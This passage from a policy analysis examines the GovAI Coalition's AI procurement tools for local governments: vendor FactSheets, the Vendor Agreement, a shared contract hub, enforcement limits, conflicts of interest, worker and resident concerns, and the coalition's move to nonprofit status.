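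Vendors also use the form to advertise. They told the researchers they wanted to stand out from competitors and "maximize the eyeballs" on their products. One answered the question about performance by reporting a 70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time, which doesn't show whether the reports were accurate. Some buyers encouraged this approach. A finance specialist at a small city said they didn't care how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem.

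These reasons show a weakness in the coalition's original theory. A vendor can answer once only if many agencies can see its answers, and the coalition decided in 2024 to make the registry public. But vendors are most guarded about what they disclose publicly. If an agency has to go back to the vendor for the important details, the registry saves much less work.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should use the FactSheet to start a conversation, not to certify quality. If a vendor says it handles bias through "mandatory human review", the agency has reason to ask who the reviewers are and what they check. One city privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to treat the form as a "gotcha". For evidence of quality, the researchers recommend independent audits, trials, direct testing and agencies sharing their experiences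 as customers.

In interviews, the researchers raised the idea of a "GovAI Stamp of Approval", or badges based on how well a vendor completed its FactSheet. They advise the coalition not to base any quality certification solely on the FactSheet. A badge for detailed answers might encourage better disclosure, but buyers could easily mistake it for a sign that the product works.

In TechBetter's *New research*, Dotan writes that vendors "are not providing useful information for decision making," which is blunter than the joint paper. Neither her summary nor the paper includes a response from the coalition, although its leaders were partners in the research.

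### What vendors agree to

The Vendor Agreement is potentially a much stronger tool because an agency can make it part of a contract. According to the GovAI Coalition, its ten provisions include ones on performance, algorithmic bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing. The agreement also requires the vendor to submit a FactSheet and keep it up to date. An agency's legal, procurement and technology staff adapt the text, include it when they invite bids and attach it to the final contract. The agreement binds the vendor only once it is part of that contract. The coalition is not a party to the contract, and it tells agencies to get their own legal advice before using its documents.

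Putting the FactSheet into a contract would stop vendors from refusing to complete it, but their answers could still be vague. An agency that wants test results would be safer if the contract specified them, along with the test method and data, than if it only required the vendor to fill in the form.

Vendors may also reject the terms. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* guide lists the Vendor Agreement among several models, including others from the European Union and Australia, and warns that unrealistic demands can delay or end a negotiation. It advises agencies buying an off-the-shelf product to check how far the vendor's standard terms meet their needs. Agencies have more room to write their own requirements when they commission a customized system. The Vendor Agreement is therefore probably easiest to use for customized systems and hardest for a small town buying a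 standard AI assistant.

There is little public evidence of how often vendors have signed the agreement. The coalition's August 2025 slides give counts of FactSheets and shared contracts, but not of contracts that contain the agreement. The District of Columbia's similar addendum shows that such terms can spread, but not that any vendor has accepted them. The City of San Francisco added AI provisions to its standard contract templates in January 2026. A San Francisco official had helped with the coalition's Phase 1 documents, so the two may be connected, but there is no evidence that the city used the coalition's text.

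Government contracts seem to contain few protections like the coalition's. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari examined more than 1,000 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They classified 77% of the provisions as boilerplate, while only 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These percentages don't show how many contracts had adequate protection, since one good clause could be enough, and the sample covers state contracts, whereas the coalition's members are mostly local. Kim and Kesari want states to require vendor fact sheets before awarding or renewing a contract. The coalition's version is voluntary.

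### Sharing contracts

The coalition has also tried to help agencies buy through each other's contracts. In cooperative purchasing, one agency runs the competition and negotiates the terms, and others can then buy on those terms. In November 2024, the coalition's cooperative purchasing committee was aiming to create a way to connect agencies that wanted to buy the same thing, and to reach up to three cooperative agreements.

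The main result so far is the AI Contract Hub, an online collection of contracts that agencies can search for free. *GovAI Coalition and Pavilion introduce AI contract hub* (Andrews, 2025) reported in February that the coalition had launched the hub with Pavilion, a company that runs a platform for shared government contracts. By August the hub had more than 50 contracts, and the coalition said that members had submitted over 100 cooperative purchasing contracts. It did not explain why the two figures differ.

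When the hub launched, Pavilion predicted that it would cut the time and cost of buying AI, introduce agencies to more vendors and strengthen their collective bargaining power. Pavilion has an interest in the hub's success, and its claim about bargaining power needs the most caution. An agency that can see what another city paid, or which clauses its vendor accepted, is in a better position to negotiate. But agencies still negotiate separately unless they seek bids together, and an agency that reuses a finished contract has to accept most of the terms another agency agreed to.

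The contracts in Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub* may relate only loosely to the coalition's standards. The hub's public page gives three examples: a Texas contract with Ernst & Young for AI products and services, one with Automotus for automated curb management, and a University of California contract with Kelly Services for temporary and professional IT staff. The page does not describe any of them as containing the Vendor Agreement. The California contract's number begins with 2021, which suggests it predates the coalition.

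Kim and Kesari point out that cooperative purchasing can also concentrate risk, because many governments end up with the same contractual terms. Other agencies could easily get any strong audit rights the first agency negotiated, but if it forgot to ask for test results, they could as easily inherit that omission, sometimes for years. The hub could therefore spread the coalition's terms much faster than persuading agencies one at a time would, but only if its contracts include those terms.

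## How far can voluntary coordination among agencies go?

Voluntary coordination has been enough to get the GovAI Coalition's wording into some cities' policies and bidding documents. But the coalition can't make an agency adopt that wording, and nobody has the job of checking whether an agency follows a policy it has adopted.

Few people have criticized the coalition directly. A participant from Portland, Oregon, raised a legal objection, and an unnamed member of the public asked about conflicts of interest. A San José councilmember, a city workers' union and three researchers have criticized how governments are adopting AI, and some of their concerns apply to the coalition too. No prominent critic seems to have raised the objections about enforcement and staffing, but they follow from the coalition's own records.

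### No power to enforce

The GovAI Coalition has never claimed any authority over its members, so an agency can belong for years without changing how it buys or uses AI. In December 2023, it told members that for the AI FactSheet, "formal agency adoption is optional." An agency could become a core member for Phase 2 by signing a letter, but the coalition said in written answers to the public that the letter was "just for voting next year."

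A template becomes binding when someone with authority over an agency's staff makes it a rule, which may take a council vote or only an executive's approval. Under the GovAI Coalition's template manual, the chief information officer approves AI policies. The manual leaves a blank where an agency names the body, such as a city council, that has final authority over certain high-risk uses.

San José shows that a template can become binding policy. The city's *San Jose AI Policy 1.7.12* (2024) has the same main parts as the coalition's template: principles, roles and prohibited uses. Staff must put each AI system through a review, obtain technical documentation and follow the city's incident response plan. When the privacy officer asks, the department overseeing a purchase must require the vendor to supply that documentation, for example on a FactSheet. If a system stops producing a positive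 outcome, the city must stop using it unless the chief information officer grants an exception. An employee who violates the policy can lose their job, and the city may treat a contractor's violation as a breach of contract.

All of this force comes from the city's power as an employer and a customer. San José is also an unusually easy case, because the officials responsible for its policy, including Khaled Tawfik and Albert Gehami, were leading the coalition too.

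The FactSheet is less binding in the District of Columbia, where the purchasing handbook only advises buyers to require it. An agency there could still skip it.

Other cities have borrowed smaller parts of the templates. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) reports that most of the cities interviewed did not plan to use the templates unchanged and preferred to "selectively adopt" the items that mattered most to them. Cities added FactSheet questions to their requests for bids, and many employees took language from the Vendor Agreement. A change to a standard bidding document gets less attention than a council vote, but it may have more effect because every later bidder has to respond to it.

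The coalition's templates work only if the purchase goes through the purchasing office. One employee told Eslami, Heidari and colleagues (2025) that her city's centralized process made her fairly confident of catching any AI system. But their paper, *Procuring Public-Sector AI*, found that local governments often lacked clear accountability for purchases below a certain cost. It also notes that employees can use free AI tools without buying anything, and that vendors add AI features to ordinary software. A city could make every coalition template mandatory for new contracts and still miss AI acquired in these ways.

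There is a good case for keeping adoption optional, because the members work under different state laws and a coalition that required every agency to adopt its documents would probably be much smaller. The GovAI Coalition invites policymakers to "borrow, edit, and adopt" its templates, so a city can drop a clause that its lawyers reject and keep the rest. But a city can just as easily drop the clauses that would take the most work to enforce.

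### How many agencies have adopted the templates?

The GovAI Coalition gave one of its committees the goal of getting "100 agencies adopting some part of our templates" within 12 months. It marked this goal as complete in November 2024, when it had over 500 member agencies.

The coalition reported reaching its goal of 100 adopters for the templates but did not give the actual count, which could have been 105 or 300. It also did not say whether all the adopters were members. Anyone may copy the documents, so some of the 100 could have been outside the coalition. The share of members that had adopted the templates could therefore be higher or lower than a fifth.

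The figure is an even weaker measure of how much agencies use the templates. A city whose council passed the whole AI Policy would count once, and so might a district that copied two FactSheet questions into a request for bids. Neither would have had to show that its staff followed the new rules.

The coalition's later claims are no more precise. In slides from August 2025, it listed creating AI policies based on the templates among the achievements of its "over 2,500 members", but did not say how many policies they had created. In the same slides, it asked agencies to upload their finished policies to a shared repository. A count of the uploaded policies would be much better evidence, since readers could compare each policy with the template. The coalition does not appear to have published such a count.

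Even a good count would not show how many agencies wrote a policy because of the coalition. In a poll that the GovAI Coalition reported in December 2023, three months before the templates came out, 9.1% of respondents had an AI policy, 45.5% were drafting one and 45.5% planned to. Those percentages would fit a poll of only 11 people, at a time when the coalition had over 100 agencies. For agencies like those in the poll, which all had a policy or already intended to write one, the templates' main effects were probably to save work and to change what the policies contained.

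### An objection from Oregon

Some agencies may not be legally allowed to use all of the tools. Around the start of Phase 2, a participant from Portland said the city's procurement staff had advised that vetting AI vendors "can be illegal in Oregon" because of laws on transparency and fairness to vendors. The GovAI Coalition replied that it had heard everything from "this is necessary" to "this cannot be done", and that it thought the real issue was what an agency asks and how it gets the information. It invited Portland to continue the discussion in two of its committees.

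Portland's staff advised only that vetting can be illegal, and neither side cited a particular statute. The risk probably depends on when the vetting happens. If a city asks every bidder the same questions in an open competition, they all have the same chance to answer. But if a group of agencies screens companies in advance and a city then considers only those that passed, an excluded company could complain that it never had a fair chance to compete.

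If that is the main problem, the AI Registry is fairly safe, because a listing doesn't imply approval. A seal of approval, which researchers have discussed with vendors and agencies, would be riskier.

Oregon agencies have also continued to take part. Portland is on the GovAI Coalition's public membership list, and TriMet, the area's transit agency, has a seat on the board and chaired the registry committee in 2024. Their participation suggests that Oregon law does not rule out the coalition's work altogether, but it does not show that an Oregon city can safely use every coalition tool. The coalition does not appear to have published a fuller answer for Oregon buyers.

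### Can small agencies use the tools?

Officials at some agencies found time to write the tools, with help from a small team in San José. Using them also takes time and expertise, which small agencies often lack. Eslami and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of small, medium and large cities, and list a lack of expertise about AI's risks among the problems local governments share. They wrote their guide to complement the coalition's documents, and a San José analyst who worked on the coalition gave them comments.

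The GovAI Coalition offers agencies a seven-step plan for getting started. An agency first reviews the coalition's framework, then chooses people to cover cybersecurity, legal questions, purchasing and technology, plus a volunteer to become its "AI Expert". These should be existing staff, though one person can fill several roles and the expert can learn on the job. The agency then agrees on a policy with its leaders, including any uses it will never allow. It shares the templates with the team, looks for useful applications, trains its staff and tells other members how it went.

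A water district with 20 employees could do a lot of this. It could ban a few uses, send a vendor the FactSheet and start from another agency's contract. It would have more trouble judging the vendor's answers, and Kuehnert and colleagues found that vendors' answers were often thin. If one manager is the buyer, the technology lead and the AI expert, the district also loses the second opinion that separate roles are meant to provide, because that manager would be reviewing their own choice of product.

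Larger members could evaluate products for smaller ones, but this comes close to the joint vetting that worried Portland's procurement staff. The coalition's one-to-one help with governance avoids that problem but takes a lot of labor. The GovAI Coalition's *Executive Director* job posting mentions more than 600 volunteers, about a fifth of the people registered as members. The coalition did not explain who counts as a volunteer, so it is unclear how many could regularly help another agency.

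### Conflicts of interest

The coalition keeps companies off its board and out of its procurement work, but a company could still gain influence in other ways.

After the GovAI Coalition opened to companies and nonprofits, a member of the public asked whether it would do any analysis to ensure its processes were free of conflicts of interest. The coalition replied that it reported its work on its website, would keep holding public meetings and was still led "by government practitioners, for government practitioners". Openness makes conflicts easier to spot, but the coalition did not promise the analysis.

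The question matters more now because companies may soon provide part of the budget. The coalition plans to earn money from paid events, training and private-sector sponsorships, according to Macasero. A company could then sponsor the coalition while submitting FactSheets to the registry and negotiating with members over the Vendor Agreement. Staff whose salaries depended on that money might hesitate to propose a tougher contract clause or publish an unflattering finding about vendors.

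There is no evidence that this has happened, and sponsorship could pay for the help that small agencies need. The GovAI Coalition also wants its future director to protect its "independence, credibility, and public-interest mission" while raising money. But it does not appear to have published rules on which sponsors it would accept or how much it would take from any one sponsor. Such rules, and a public list of sponsors and amounts, would answer the question better than open meetings.

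### Workers and residents

When the San José City Council discussed the coalition's future in April 2026, Councilmember Peter Ortiz was concerned that AI could discriminate against marginalized communities and city employees. He also asked what guardrails there should be for jobs, and noted that Silicon Valley companies were shrinking the teams that had built the AI tools now automating their work. Mayor Matt Mahan replied that it was up to the city to ensure that the tools make its workforce more productive "but are not deployed as a labor replacement", Macasero reports.

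Mahan's reply was a statement of intent. San José had a $56 million deficit and had recently imposed a targeted hiring freeze, so it had a financial reason to do the same work with fewer people. The city's 2024 policy promised employees education and training, but its list of prohibited uses did not mention replacing them. The policy addressed Ortiz's other concern more strongly by banning fully automated decisions that substantially affect people's rights or safety without meaningful human oversight. The city approved an updated policy framework in the same week as the council meeting.

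City workers want firmer protection. In March 2026, AFSCME Local 101, San José's largest public-sector union, proposed barring the city from using AI to replace workers, according to StateScoop's *San Jose, California, city leaders vote to make AI coalition an independent nonprofit*. If the city agreed to this in a union contract, the commitment would be binding, unlike the coalition's templates. By September, labor leaders from several industries were forming their own coalition to give workers more say over technology, according to San José Spotlight's *South Bay coalition wants to protect workers from tech* (2026).

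The GovAI Coalition could write model terms on jobs, but the officials on its board are on the employers' side of that negotiation. The coalition has one committee for relations with vendors and another for relations with residents, but none for workers or unions.

Residents still have little power in the coalition. The GovAI Coalition's template manual describes an agency as "ultimately accountable" to the public and says the agency "aims to involve the public" when it reviews high-risk systems, but an agency could adopt that wording without ever holding a meeting. Civil society groups cannot vote for the board, and the coalition's definition of civil society excludes citizens acting on their own. A resident with a complaint about a city chatbot is probably better off going to the city council, because its members answer to voters.

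Kleiman, Gordon and Garcia (2025) make a broader criticism in *Making AI Work for the Public*. They interviewed about 40 officials and experts and ran pilots in three cities, including San José. They found that chief information officers were the main people writing the rules on AI in government, and that governments were mostly using AI to make existing processes more efficient. They argue that governments should pay more attention to what residents need and whether residents trust them.

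Kleiman and colleagues direct this criticism at the whole field, and they count peer coalitions among the promising developments because coalitions give more of a role to the people who run government systems. They were also promoting their own framework. Still, the criticism fits the GovAI Coalition fairly well. Its board has included the chief information officers of San José, San Diego and Bellevue. A FactSheet can help them buy a chatbot more carefully, but it doesn't show whether residents would rather have shorter waits to speak to a person.

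### Becoming a nonprofit

San José responded to the problems of money and staffing by making the coalition independent. On 7 April 2026, the city council voted unanimously to establish it as a nonprofit corporation. The resolution, reproduced in tldrgov's *City Council* (2026), also let the city manager spend a $150,000 grant from the private Packard Foundation on the transition. Tawfik told the council that being a city initiative limited the coalition's ability to grow and secure funding. According to a city memo described by San José Spotlight, other foundations were interested in supporting the coalition but reluctant while it remained government-backed.

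Under the plan, board members will still be government officials, but they will serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers. No city, including San José, will have a reserved seat. Because members won't be speaking for their cities, the board may find it easier to take a position on a federal rule, but its decisions will also commit those cities to even less. San José may remain influential in practice. Its chief innovation officer, Stephen Caines, told Government Technology that the city would "continue to lead and shape" the coalition's growth.

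Tawfik expected the coalition to need about nine months, until roughly January 2027, to obtain federal tax-exempt status as a charity. In the meantime it would have a fiscal sponsor, an existing nonprofit that receives and manages money for a project. By September 2026, it had joined the Hopewell Fund on this basis and was looking for its first executive director, according to Industry Insider — California's *GovAI Coalition Looks to Fill New Top Leadership Spot*. It does not appear to have announced an appointment or its own charitable status since. The council approved an independent nonprofit, but the coalition still seems to be a project of the Hopewell Fund.

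Paid staff would help most with capacity, because they could answer a small town's questions during working hours. But the funding is still modest. The Packard Foundation's *Hopewell Fund* page lists $118,000 over 12 months for the move out of the city government and $450,000 over 36 months for core support. The larger grant averages $150,000 a year, which is less than the director's minimum advertised salary of $185,000. The coalition also wants the director to hire a small team, so it will need more money soon. If much of that comes from corporate sponsors, the coalition will depend less on San José but be more exposed to conflicts of interest.

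The choice of the Hopewell Fund as fiscal sponsor could cause a smaller problem. The coalition has described itself as working "across party lines" since 2023, but some governments in conservative states may be wary of its association with the fund. The Packard Foundation classifies nine of its 15 listed grants to Hopewell under reproductive health, including some for access to abortion. However, fiscal sponsors often host unrelated projects, and no member appears to have objected.

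Nonprofit status will not give the coalition the power to require agencies to adopt its templates, and an Oregon city must still follow Oregon's purchasing laws. It also will not give residents or unions seats on the board, and only government representatives and staff may attend the December Town Hall discussion of the coalition's future, according to Government Technology.
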